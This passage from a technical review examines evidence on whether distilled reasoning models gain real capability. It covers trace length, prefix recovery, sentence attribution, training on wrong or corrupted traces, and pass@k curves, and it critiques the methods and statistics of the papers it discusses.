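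Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, asked whether distilled students inherit this pattern. They tested 14 models: DeepSeek-R1, its six students, DeepSeek-V3, and six instruction-tuned models matching the students in family and size. The six tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations such as who is taller than whom, and everyday judgements about causes.

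For each model, they correlated the length of its reasoning with human reaction time:

$$r = \operatorname{Corr}(\log C, \log T),$$

where $C$ is the number of tokens the model wrote on a problem and $T$ is the time people took over it. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.56 for V3, 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.34 for the students. The students did match R1's overall spread of lengths. But their pattern of which problems got longer traces resembled R1's slightly less than the instruction-tuned models' did (0.32 and 0.39), a difference that could be chance.

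Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied R1's wordiness without its way of allocating effort. They add what they call a linear inflation law, according to which students multiply their base model's output by about 2.44 whatever the difficulty. This can't explain the fall in correlation. Multiplying every length by the same number only adds a constant to its logarithm, and a constant leaves a correlation unchanged:

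$$\operatorname{Corr}(\log(2.44\,C), \log T) = \operatorname{Corr}(\log C + \log 2.44, \log T) = \operatorname{Corr}(\log C, \log T).$$

The correlation could only have fallen if the students' relative lengths across problems changed. The figure of 2.44 comes from comparing each model's average tokens per unit of accuracy, so it doesn't describe what happens on single problems.

The comparison with "pre-distillation" models is also inexact. Hu and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, but five of the six students started from base models. They counted only the marked reasoning section for students, but the whole reply for instruction-tuned models.

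Even if the mismatch with human effort is real, it does not show that the students lack a capability. In Hu and colleagues' results, all six students were more accurate than their instruction-tuned counterparts, even though the counterparts matched human effort better. The students averaged 90.0% and the counterparts 85.7%. On the relations task, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 89.5% and its counterpart 66.3%.

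A capable system need not find the same things hard as people do. A pocket calculator takes about as long to multiply 7 × 8 as 4,317 × 286. Human reaction times partly reflect limits of human memory that a model may not share. Researchers also dispute what trace length measures. Hu and colleagues describe an exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which critics argued that trace length may not reflect real computation, and de Varda's team replied that it tracks known dimensions of difficulty.

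The result is more useful as a warning about cost, because a student that writes thousands of tokens on easy problems is expensive to run. A long trace is also poor evidence that the problem required one.

### Finishing a correct solution

Prefix recovery gives a model the beginning of a correct solution and measures how often it can finish. The method comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*. They revealed 25%, 50% or 75% of a verified solution, sampled four continuations at each point, and marked the final answers. A model's recovery score for one solution $y$ is its share of successes over the 12 attempts:

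$$R(y) = \frac{1}{12} \sum_{f \in \{0.25,\, 0.50,\, 0.75\}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{4} V_{f,k}(y),$$

where $V_{f,k}(y)$ is 1 if continuation $k$ from fraction $f$ reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise.

Starting a model from different points in a trace can help locate a difficulty. In DeepSeek's published sample about $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, a model given the trace up to this formula still has to think of factoring 289, but if it is also given the factors 1 × 289, only a little algebra is left. If the model succeeds from the later point and fails from the earlier one, the step it is missing is probably the factoring.

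On the same 1,000 solutions, average recovery was 71.0% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% at 1.7 billion and 91.9% at 4 billion. Half of the solutions were "fragile", meaning that the smallest model rarely succeeded on them. Recovery on these rose from 48.0% with the smallest model to 84.8% with the largest. Some of that rise is expected because Li and colleagues selected these solutions for the smallest model's poor results, which left the larger models plenty of room to do better.

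Li and colleagues measured recovery in these models before distillation, to predict which would benefit from a teacher's traces, so the scores don't show whether distillation improved reasoning. They then trained models to match the teacher's probabilities at each token on solutions to GSM8K problems, and tested them on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems. The 0.6-billion-parameter model gained 4.3 points and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 2.6. The 4-billion-parameter model gained nothing, and an 8-billion-parameter model lost a point. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to capacity, since larger models can already follow most of the solutions. But they updated all the weights of the two small models and used LoRA for the two large ones, so the training method could also explain the pattern.

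An evaluator could test distillation by running the same procedure on the base model and the student, using the same partial solutions. If the student finishes many more of them, it has become better at carrying out the later steps, and answer format is an unlikely explanation as long as both models' answers are readable. The evaluator would also need to have both models attempt the problems without a partial solution. A model that can solve the whole problem alone will usually finish it from the middle too, so a high score may reflect ordinary problem-solving rather than an ability to use someone else's reasoning.

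*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could build on partial traces from other models. Some traces already contained the answer, which made the task trivial and inflated the scores. Even then, models often rejected the correct answer and moved to a wrong path. A low score may therefore mean that a model can't do the remaining mathematics, or only that it handles an unfamiliar style of reasoning badly. If the test uses the teacher's traces, a student trained on that teacher's style has an advantage unrelated to mathematics. Using correct solutions from a different source, rewritten in several styles, would reduce that advantage.

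### Tracing sentences to the teacher

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, compared probabilities to estimate where a student's sentences come from. They let a student answer test questions, then fed each response back into the teacher, the base model and the student. For a sentence of $m$ tokens, they took the geometric mean of each model's token probabilities,

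$$p = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p_k\Big),$$

and labelled the sentence by comparing the three values. They worked with whole sentences because the teacher and the base model may split text into tokens differently.

If all three values lie within 0.1 of one another, the sentence is "shared". Otherwise the label depends on whether the teacher's value and the base model's differ by more than a second threshold, which varied between 0.1 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.15, some invented values would give these labels:

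| Teacher | Base model | Student | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 | Shared: distillation changed little |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.85 | From the teacher |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | From the base model |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.85 | Boosted: both had it, and distillation made it likelier |

They applied the method to two DeepSeek students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and to LIMO-v2, a larger student trained on only 800 examples. The test questions came from AIME 2024 and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At a typical position in a response, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of what the students wrote, so the students had not simply reverted to their earlier behavior on new problems. In both DeepSeek students, correct responses had a larger share of teacher sentences and a smaller share of boosted sentences than incorrect responses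 did.

The labels don't establish that boosted sentences reflect elicitation or that teacher sentences reflect new capability. Liu, Yan and colleagues point out that the base model may also be able to write a sentence that gets the teacher label. The label requires only that the base model assign the sentence a lower probability than the teacher does, so a remark such as "Wait, let me check that" can get it as easily as a clever step can.

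Another difficulty is that the labels on the 7-billion-parameter student's sentences quickly shifted to "teacher" after about 4,000 tokens. Liu, Yan and colleagues explain that the student's base model works well only up to about that length. Beyond it, the base model may assign low probabilities even to simple arithmetic that it could do in a short reply, and the sentence would be labelled "teacher". The student has probably learned to continue reasoning for longer, which is useful, but the label doesn't show that it learned any new mathematics.

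Liu, Yan and colleagues explicitly define better reasoning in distillation as closer agreement with the teacher's output probabilities. When they substituted OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the real teacher, R1, few sentences received the teacher label, so the method detects resemblance to a particular teacher. Teacher-like sentences are correlated with correct answers, but this doesn't show that the resemblance helps, because easier problems could produce more of both.

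In one experiment that bears on this, they collected several responses from the same teacher to each training question and trained on the one with the most teacher sentences. Across four pairs of teacher and student, this raised average accuracy on mathematics by 1.7 to 2.5 points compared with choosing responses at random. But longer responses have room for more teacher sentences. In one of the four settings, accuracy was 56.2% with random choice, 57.9% with the longest response, and 58.7% with the response containing the most teacher sentences, so choosing by length alone produced about two thirds of the improvement. To find out whether the content of the teacher's sentences matters, researchers have to change that content in the training data and retrain the student.

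## Training on traces with damaged content

Researchers usually do this by damaging the content of the traces, keeping the trace form, and training a new student on the result. They then compare this student with the base model and with a student trained on intact traces. If $A$ stands for accuracy, the share of the gain that survives the damage is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{damaged}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

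In the earlier hypothetical example, the base model scored 45 and the student 75. If a student trained on traces with wrong answers scored 72, then $S = 27/30 = 0.9$, and correct answers would explain only about a tenth of the gain. A value near zero means the damage removed almost all of the gain, and a negative value means the student scored below its base model.

The result depends on how much content the damage really destroys, and on how much the base model could already do.

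### Ten examples

A large gain can come from very little training text. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step-by-step solutions written by Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model. For each of five mathematics benchmarks, they used solutions to ten problems similar to the benchmark's, taken from a public collection. They trained for 20 passes, then repeated the training with damaged versions of the solutions.

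| Training examples | Average on five tests (%) | Share of the gain that survived | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.76 | | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 64.04 | 100% | 81.2 |
| Wrong answers | 62.58 | 94% | 79.2 |
| Shuffled steps | 52.36 | 56% | 69.8 |
| Garbled text | 51.62 | 53% | 64.4 |
| Reasoning that doesn't match the answer | 46.74 | 34% | 48.4 |
| Final answers only | 8.3 | Below base | 16.8 |

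Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from format, not better reasoning. By format they mean the step-by-step layout of a solution more than the boxed answer. The last row is consistent with this. Training on bare answers gave the model plenty of practice at presenting an answer, but its average fell to 8.3%, probably because it learned to skip the working.

In the rows in between, shuffling the steps or attaching the wrong reasoning removed between 44% and 66% of the gain. These changes should have had little effect if only the step-by-step look mattered. On MATH500, the student trained on mismatched solutions scored 48.4%, almost six points below the base model.

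The baseline is also uncertain because two tables in the paper give different scores for the untrained model on CollegeMath, 21.6% and 37.5%, while its scores on the other four tests differ by at most 2.4 points. The averages above use 21.6%; with 37.5%, the share surviving would fall from 56% to 49% for shuffled steps and from 34% to 25% for mismatched solutions. The students trained on shuffled and garbled text scored 21.8% and 28.2% on CollegeMath, which would then be below the untrained model's score. A better prompt might also have produced some of the gains, since Liu and colleagues got 69.0% on MATH500 from the same untrained model by giving it only the question.

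Yang and colleagues repeated the training on correct solutions five times, drawing new problems each time, and the scores had a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points on each of four tests. They report no repeats for the damaged data. On GSM8K, the students from these repeats averaged 89.9%, compared with 84.2% for the student trained on correct solutions in the main comparison. The student trained on wrong answers scored 88.2%, so its apparent advantage on that test is probably due to chance in a single run.

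Ten solutions cannot contain the mathematics needed for hundreds of varied problems, so the gain comes mostly from eliciting ability that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. The gain also depends on the base model. The same recipe raised DeepSeek-Math-7B only from 9.9% to 10.2% on six tests. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues also report notable gains from fewer than 920 examples.

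The experiment is much weaker evidence about large training runs. Yang and colleagues used up to 2,500 examples from each part of their collection, but the average on four tests never rose above the 65.3% reached with ten. They take this as a sign that imitating the format quickly stops helping. But their teacher averaged only 66.8% on those tests, so a student copying its solutions had almost no room to improve.

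The ten-example student scored 81.2% on MATH500. DeepSeek's student, trained from the same base model on about 800,000 samples from a far stronger teacher, scored 94.1% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. Different evaluation settings and the much longer responses of DeepSeek's student may account for some of the 13-point gap, but ten examples evidently do not reproduce everything the larger training run achieved.

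### Random digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. They trained one student on 4,618 traces with correct answers, one on the same number of traces with wrong answers, and others on damaged copies of the correct traces. Some of the damage was inside the steps, such as random digits, and some changed which steps appeared and in what order.

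| Training traces | Average on four maths tests (%) | Share of the gain that survived |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.2 | |
| Correct | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1 | 73% |
| Half of the digits random | 64.2 | 83% |
| 70% of the digits random | 62.0 | 64% |
| All digits random | 2.7 | Below base |
| Reflective keywords removed | 63.0 | 72% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 16% |
| All thinking steps deleted | 49.5 | Below base |
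| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5 | Below base |

The paper's table lists the base model's average as 56.7%, but the four scores average 54.2%, the figure Li, Cao and colleagues give elsewhere.

They conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of individual steps hardly does. But training on wrong answers reduced the 12-point gain by 3.2 points, or about a quarter. That fraction is uncertain because most of the 3.2 points come from AIME 2024, where the student trained on correct traces solved 12 of the 30 problems and the student trained on wrong answers solved nine.

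The results with random digits look stranger than they are. Suppose the researchers replace a fraction $c$ of the digits, each with a random digit from 0 to 9. At any position, the original digit then appears with probability

$$(1 - c) + \frac{c}{10},$$

and each of the nine others appears with probability $c/10$. When $c = 0.7$, that gives 37% for the original digit and 7% for each of the others. The original is still by far the best guess, so a student that minimises its loss should go on preferring it. When $c = 1$, all ten digits are equally likely, and the student learns to write digits at random, including in its answers. This calculation ignores the damage to earlier digits in the trace, which makes the right one harder to infer, but it does predict a collapse somewhere between 70% and 100%. Students can tolerate many random errors because such errors don't add up to any consistent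 wrong lesson. That doesn't mean the numbers are unimportant.

To damage the structure, Li, Cao and colleagues used another model to split each trace into steps wherever the reasoning backtracked, checked itself or changed direction. They altered only the thinking, not the worked solution at the end of each sample. Shuffling every step still removed most of the gain. Students trained on shuffled steps wrote longer responses, with more reflective words, than the student trained on intact traces. More than 92% of their responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

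Deleting two thirds of the steps from the traces had a similar effect. The student used reflective words 45 times as often as the base model and wrote nine times as many tokens, but its average accuracy was 53.5%, slightly below the base model's. These students learned the format of a reasoning trace but gained little or no accuracy, so the format alone cannot explain the gain from intact traces. A student trained on traces without the reflective keywords kept most of that gain, so not every feature of the format is necessary.

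Whether this result supports the paper's subtitle, "structure, not content", depends on how one separates the two. Shuffling keeps every sentence but destroys the argument, which is as much a loss of content as of form. In DeepSeek's sample about $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, for example, factoring 289 makes sense only after the trace has derived that expression. A fairer reading is that a student needs to see steps that follow from one another, but can still learn when some of them are wrong.

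Shuffling did less harm in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where training on shuffled examples still produced 56% of the gain. Their base model probably had more to gain from learning to lay out and finish a solution, which shuffled examples can still teach. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model already scored 84.8% on MATH500, so it had little to gain from learning layout.

Li, Cao and colleagues also trained the base model on short, correct solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. This lowered its score on all four tests, for example from 84.8% to 70.4% on MATH500, so training on correct solutions is not sufficient for a gain. But the student trained on short solutions averaged 687 tokens per AIME problem, while the student trained on long traces averaged 15,902, so the extra computation may explain some of the difference in their scores.

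### Traces written for their style

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) identified patterns of structure and wording that characterise successful reasoning traces. They then trained students on either traces from a reasoning model or synthetic traces built to reproduce those patterns. The two groups performed comparably, and performance rose even when the synthetic traces led to wrong answers. Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies significantly on surface patterns. However, a synthetic trace can still contain meaningful problem-solving steps, so the comparison leaves open whether the same patterns would help if the mathematics between them were nonsense.

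In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used Gemma-2-27B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, to paraphrase human-written solutions to competition problems, instructing it to preserve correctness and add no new details. The raw Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH500 after training on the original solutions and 20% after training on the paraphrases. The raw 9-billion-parameter model scored 30% and 37%, respectively.

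Chandra and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text resembling what it would write itself. Their direct evidence for this is slight, since paraphrasing the solutions only reduced perplexity, which is lower for text that a model predicts well, from 3.996 to 3.873. Regardless of the instructions, a paraphrase may also include a step that the human author skipped, which changes the content as well as the wording.

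*The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) reports that polished answers from a stronger model often received higher quality scores, yet training small models on them could lead to worse performance than training on the small models' own answers. The small models learned better when their answers kept their original style but had the mistakes corrected, which is some evidence that familiar style and correct content both help.

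Developers who want to protect their models can also change a teacher's style to make its traces harder to learn from. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes prompts that do this. One requires the teacher to reach a specific wrong answer, retract it, and then solve the problem correctly from scratch. Another requires dense technical jargon. Making a style more extreme can lower correctness, so this method does not cleanly separate style from content either.

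### How wrong is a wrong trace?

Many of these experiments classify a trace as wrong if its final answer is wrong. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used that definition on a larger scale in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems from Qwen3-4B, with its long thinking mode switched off, which produced 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They trained separate students on the two sets and tested them on five maths benchmarks, averaging over 16 attempts per problem.

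| Base model | Before training (%) | Correct traces (%) | Wrong traces (%) | Share of the gain that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, raw | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, raw | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raw | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |

Yu, Liang and colleagues find that students trained on wrong traces kept 94.7% of the gain from training on correct ones. This figure includes runs with a different loss function. When they repeated the comparison with long traces from the teacher's thinking mode, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 46.5% with correct traces and 44.4% with wrong ones, so it kept about 92% of the gain.

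They also tested the students on AIME 2026. The base models averaged 1.3%, the students trained on correct traces 5.5%, and the students trained on wrong traces 5.6%. With the other loss function, the two kinds of student scored 6.2% and 7.1%. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these small gains, because the problems are newer than all four base models. But 5.5% of a 30-problem competition is fewer than two problems, and a test this hard could easily hide a difference between the two kinds of student.

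A more informative check tested the student on the training problems themselves, where the raw Qwen3-4B scored 13.1%. After training on wrong traces for the same problems, it scored 34.6%, close to the 36.4% it reached with correct traces. If the student had mainly memorised the answers in its training text, its score should have fallen. This is limited evidence against memorisation, though, because each problem had more than eight wrong traces on average, and if their answers differed, the student was unlikely to memorise any one of them.

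It is tempting to conclude that the content of the traces is irrelevant. One of the wrong traces in the study shows why that goes too far. The problem asks for the product

$$\frac{8}{4} \cdot \frac{12}{8} \cdot \frac{16}{12} \cdots \frac{2008}{2004}.$$

The trace reduces each factor to the form $(k+1)/k$ and writes out the cancellation of nearly all the terms. It mistakenly starts counting at $k = 2$ instead of 1, so it arrives at $503/2$ instead of 502, but it still contains every idea a student would need. Yu, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces are nearly correct in this way, and say that their conclusion applies most directly to local errors, not to a complete collapse of reasoning.

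Traces with correct answers can also contain flawed reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten correct-answer and ten wrong-answer traces from each of two teachers. Among the wrong-answer traces, they found only minor problems in six from the first teacher and seven from the second. Among the correct-answer traces, four from the first teacher and two from the second were fundamentally flawed. One of these flawed traces counts the ways to choose four courses from six when the choice must include English and at least one of two maths courses. In the case with English and only one maths course, the trace chooses one of the three remaining subjects when it should choose two. There are three ways to do either, so the total is still nine, the correct answer.

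Sets of traces sorted by final answer therefore differ much less in content than their labels suggest. If 90% of the steps are valid in one set and 80% in the other, it would not be surprising for students trained on them to perform similarly, even if the students learn from the valid steps.

The base model may also leave little room for a difference between students trained on correct and damaged traces. Yu, Liang and colleagues trained the raw Qwen2.5-7B on more than 22,000 correct traces, and it scored 71.5% on a sample of MATH problems and 33.7% on OlympiadBench. Yang and colleagues trained the same base model on ten solutions per test, and it scored 69.8% on MATH500 and 34.7% on OlympiadBench. The two teams used different sampling settings and sets of MATH problems. Even so, if ten examples can produce most of the gain on these two tests, the correctness of thousands of traces can have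 little further effect on the scores.

Another experiment by Yu, Liang and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained two larger base models only on problems that each could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. There were 444 such problems for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 643 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The gains came close to those from 3,000 randomly chosen problems. They evidently did not depend on new answers to unfamiliar problems, although the teacher's traces may still have used methods that the base models did not.

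Chandra and colleagues went beyond natural mistakes by prompting Gemma-2-27B-IT to write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with the model's correct-answer traces in different proportions, trained the raw Gemma-2-2B on each mixture, and tested it on MATH500.

| Completely flawed traces in the training set | Score on MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23 |
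| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 100% | 8 |

Before training, the model scored 12% when given only the question and 17% with four worked examples in the prompt. When a quarter of the training traces were flawed, the student lost almost all of its gain over the 17% baseline, and when all of them were flawed, it scored below the 12% baseline. The same student trained on ordinary wrong-answer traces scored 19%. The student's initial loss was nearly the same on all of these training sets, between 0.55 and 0.59, so unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the decline.

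These results come from one small model, and Chandra and colleagues report the highest test accuracy reached during each run, which inflates every score somewhat. Even so, the steady decline is hard to reconcile with the view that students learn only the form of the traces. It also helps explain a result from Yu, Liang and colleagues, who added wrong traces to a small set of 512 correct ones. With five wrong traces for every correct one, the average score of their 1.7-billion-parameter student rose from 20.4% to 26.4%. The wrong traces contained ordinary mistakes by a competent teacher among many valid steps, and the larger set also meant more training.

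### A task the base models could barely do

If latent ability explains why training on wrong answers harms students so little, correct content should matter more on a task that the base model has not mastered. Chandra and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must combine three or four given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, a solution is $3 \times 7 + 5$. Three raw base models scored 0% when given only the puzzle, and at most 16% with four worked examples.

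The researchers trained each model on either 7,131 correct traces or the same number of wrong ones from Gemma-2-27B-IT. They used a wrong trace only if its final expression obeyed the puzzle's rules, so both groups of students saw answers in a valid form.

| Base model | Wrong traces (%) | Correct traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 | 34 |

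Students trained on correct traces reached about twice the accuracy of those trained on wrong ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 9% with worked examples, and training on wrong traces improved on that by only about a third as much as training on correct traces did. A wrong Countdown trace can still show the rules, the arithmetic and the habit of trying combinations, and the students evidently learned something from these, but it can't show a search that reaches the target.

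## Sampling many answers per problem: pass@k curves

The Countdown result depends on how little the base models could do before training, and one attempt per problem is a poor measure of that. A base model that solves a puzzle once in fifty attempts will usually get the same score on it, zero, as a model that can never solve it. To distinguish the two, researchers sample many answers to each problem and compute pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. They plot pass@k against $k$ for both the base model and the student.

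If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p_i)^k.$$

In the earlier hypothetical example, the student solved 30 problems that its base model had missed. If the base model has a 5% chance of solving each of them on a single attempt, it has a $1 - 0.95^{64} = 96\%$ chance of solving each one at least once in 64 attempts, so it should solve about 29 of the 30. If its chance on a single attempt is zero, it will solve none of them.

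### Estimating pass@k

The simplest estimate comes from sampling $k$ answers and checking whether any is correct, but this gives a noisy yes or no for each problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a steadier estimator from earlier work on code generation. They sample $n$ answers to each problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the correct ones, $c_i$. Over $N$ problems, the estimate is

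$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ 1 - \frac{\binom{n - c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \right].$$

The denominator is the number of groups of $k$ answers that can be drawn from the $n$ samples, and the numerator is the number of those groups with no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and $k = 3$, there are 120 groups, of which 56 contain no correct answer. The estimate is $1 - 56/120 = 0.53$.

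This estimator is unbiased (right on average) because any group of $k$ samples is itself a fair set of $k$ attempts. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 straight into the first formula would give $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$. That result is too low on average, because overestimating $p_i$ raises it by less than underestimating $p_i$ by the same amount lowers it.

When $k = n$, only one group is possible, so the estimate for each problem is again yes or no. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each curve, which is common practice. The right-hand end of each curve therefore gets no benefit from averaging, even though claims about new capability depend on it most. On a test as short as AIME, a single rare success noticeably changes the score at that end.

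### Curves that stay apart, meet or cross

A model can be more accurate than another and still have a lower pass@k. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, illustrate this with three problems. Model A solves them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and model B solves each with probability 0.5. A's accuracy is 0.601 and B's is 0.5. But with 256 attempts, A has only a 54% chance of ever solving the last problem, so its pass@256 is about 0.845, while B's is practically 1.0. The same formula gives the scores for other values of $k$:

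| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If B were the base model and A the student, accuracy alone would suggest an improvement, even though the student had nearly lost the ability to solve one of the three problems. The curves cross between one and two attempts and meet again after thousands of attempts. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts every curve would reach 100%. Any claim that a base model cannot solve a problem therefore needs to include a number of attempts.

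If the student's curve stays above the base model's at a fixed sampling budget, the student is solving problems that the base model does not solve within that budget, as one would expect from a new capability. If the curves meet, the student has mostly become more reliable at problems the base model already solved occasionally. If they cross, the student also no longer solves some of those problems within the budget.

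A better answer format can also make the curves meet. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, and the models often wrote unformatted or nonsensical responses. With enough attempts, the models also wrote correct answers in the right format, and one such answer is enough for credit. When two curves meet, an evaluator still has to count readable answers to find out whether the student became more reliable or only improved its format.

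Curves also meet when a test is too easy. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning (RLVR) raised the base Qwen2.5-7B model's accuracy on MATH500 from 34.5% to 74.4%, but pass@256 only from 96.2% to 97.2%. Most of the accuracy gain came from problems that the base model could already solve sometimes. But the base model left only about 19 of the 500 problems unsolved in 256 attempts, so the test could hardly have shown a new capability.

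### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues mainly studied RLVR and found that the curves usually crossed. After 450 steps of training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 821 unseen competition problems had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, but its pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. The training had made the model more consistent on a smaller set of problems. On AIME 2024, the raw model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while another RLVR-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

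Yue and colleagues then compared four models from one family: the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, a version trained with RLVR, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. The student's curve was well above the base model's at every $k$. They conclude that distillation gave the student reasoning patterns from its teacher that the base model lacked.

This is good evidence that the student's gain went beyond formatting and beyond making occasional successes more frequent. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the comparison involves a single student and doesn't show what in the training samples made the difference. The student also writes much longer answers, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal computation.

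### A student trained only on problems its base could solve

Kim and colleagues tried to find that out. A teacher's traces contain ways of reasoning, such as checking a result or trying another approach, as well as knowledge, such as a theorem the student has never seen. The researchers wanted to transfer only the ways of reasoning.

Their base model was the raw Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They sampled 256 answers from it for each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and discarded the questions it never solved. QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model from Alibaba, then wrote eight responses to each remaining question, and they fine-tuned the base model on up to four correct responses per question. They called the fine-tuned model "reasoning-only" because traces for problems the base model could already solve should contain no new knowledge. They compared it with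 DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, built on the same base model.

The reasoning-only student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%. On both MATH-500 and AIME 2025, its pass@k curve started above the base model's but fell below it as $k$ grew. A second reasoning-only student, made from the raw Qwen2.5-3B, also lost its lead. The first student could have learned more from QwQ-32B, which solved 76.7% of the AIME problems within 64 attempts, while the 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved 56.7% within 256.

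DeepSeek's student stayed ahead of the base model throughout. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0%, or 21 of the 30 problems, compared with 17 for the base model. The base model solved no more when Kim and colleagues doubled its attempts to 512. But a difference of four problems is small. Even if the student solved the same 17 problems plus four others, all four differences would favor the same model by chance one time in eight. The same pattern on MATH-500 strengthens the case, but AIME 2025 is the cleaner test because some older problems may have been in the base model's pretraining data.

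The MATH-500 curves cover only the 50 problems on which the base model did worst. This avoids the ceiling, but a group chosen this way includes some problems on which the base model was just unlucky. If the same samples were used both to choose the problems and to score the base model, its curve is a little too low, which would exaggerate the lead of DeepSeek's student. The same bias would favour the reasoning-only student, so that student's failure to stay ahead of the base model is more convincing.

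### Which problems were gained and lost

An average over a whole test can hide that a student got better at some problems and worse at others. Kim and colleagues therefore grouped the MATH-500 problems by how many of the base model's 256 answers were correct (0, 1–4, 5–16, 17–64, 65–128 or 129–256) and followed each group through training.

| Result after training | Reasoning-only student | DeepSeek's student |
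|---|---|---|
| Of 18 problems with 1–4 correct answers, now never solved | 7 | 2 |
| Of 34 problems with 5–16 correct answers, now in a lower group | 10 | 0 |

The reasoning-only student improved mostly on problems that the base model already solved fairly often. DeepSeek's student improved in every group, including problems the base model had never solved. There can't have been many of those, because the base model's pass@256 on the full test was 97.2%, which leaves only 14 problems.

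Some of the movement would happen without any training. If the model stays the same, a problem solved once in 256 attempts has about a 37% chance of going unsolved in the next 256, and a problem solved four times has about a 2% chance. If the 18 rarely solved problems were spread evenly between one and four successes, resampling the base model would lose two or three of them. By a similar calculation, about three of the 34 problems in the next group would drop. The reasoning-only student lost seven from the first group and ten from the second, so it probably did get worse at hard problems. DeepSeek's student lost two problems, which is no more than chance would explain.

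The same check weakens part of Kim and colleagues' account of RLVR. They report that their RLVR-trained model lost 3 of the 18 problems, but an unchanged model would be expected to lose about as many. They attribute the loss to training that sacrifices hard problems for easier ones. This is plausible because a problem on which every sampled answer is wrong provides no signal in RLVR, so easier problems determine how the model changes. An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by sampling the base model twice and using the second set of answers as a control.

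### Did new knowledge make the difference?

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends capability only when it introduces new knowledge. Their experiment does not establish this, because the two students differed in much more than the knowledge in their traces. DeepSeek's student learned from R1 on up to 800,000 samples, about half of them mathematics. The reasoning-only student learned from QwQ-32B on at most 30,000 samples, all of them answers to questions from a single collection.

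Kim and colleagues' filter also removed only about 210 of the 7,500 MATH training questions, because the base model had solved the other 97.2% at least once. A student trained on all 7,500 would have had nearly the same data, so its curve would probably not be much better. Solving a problem once also doesn't mean that the base model knows everything in the teacher's solution. The teacher may use a theorem where the base model tried cases or guessed.

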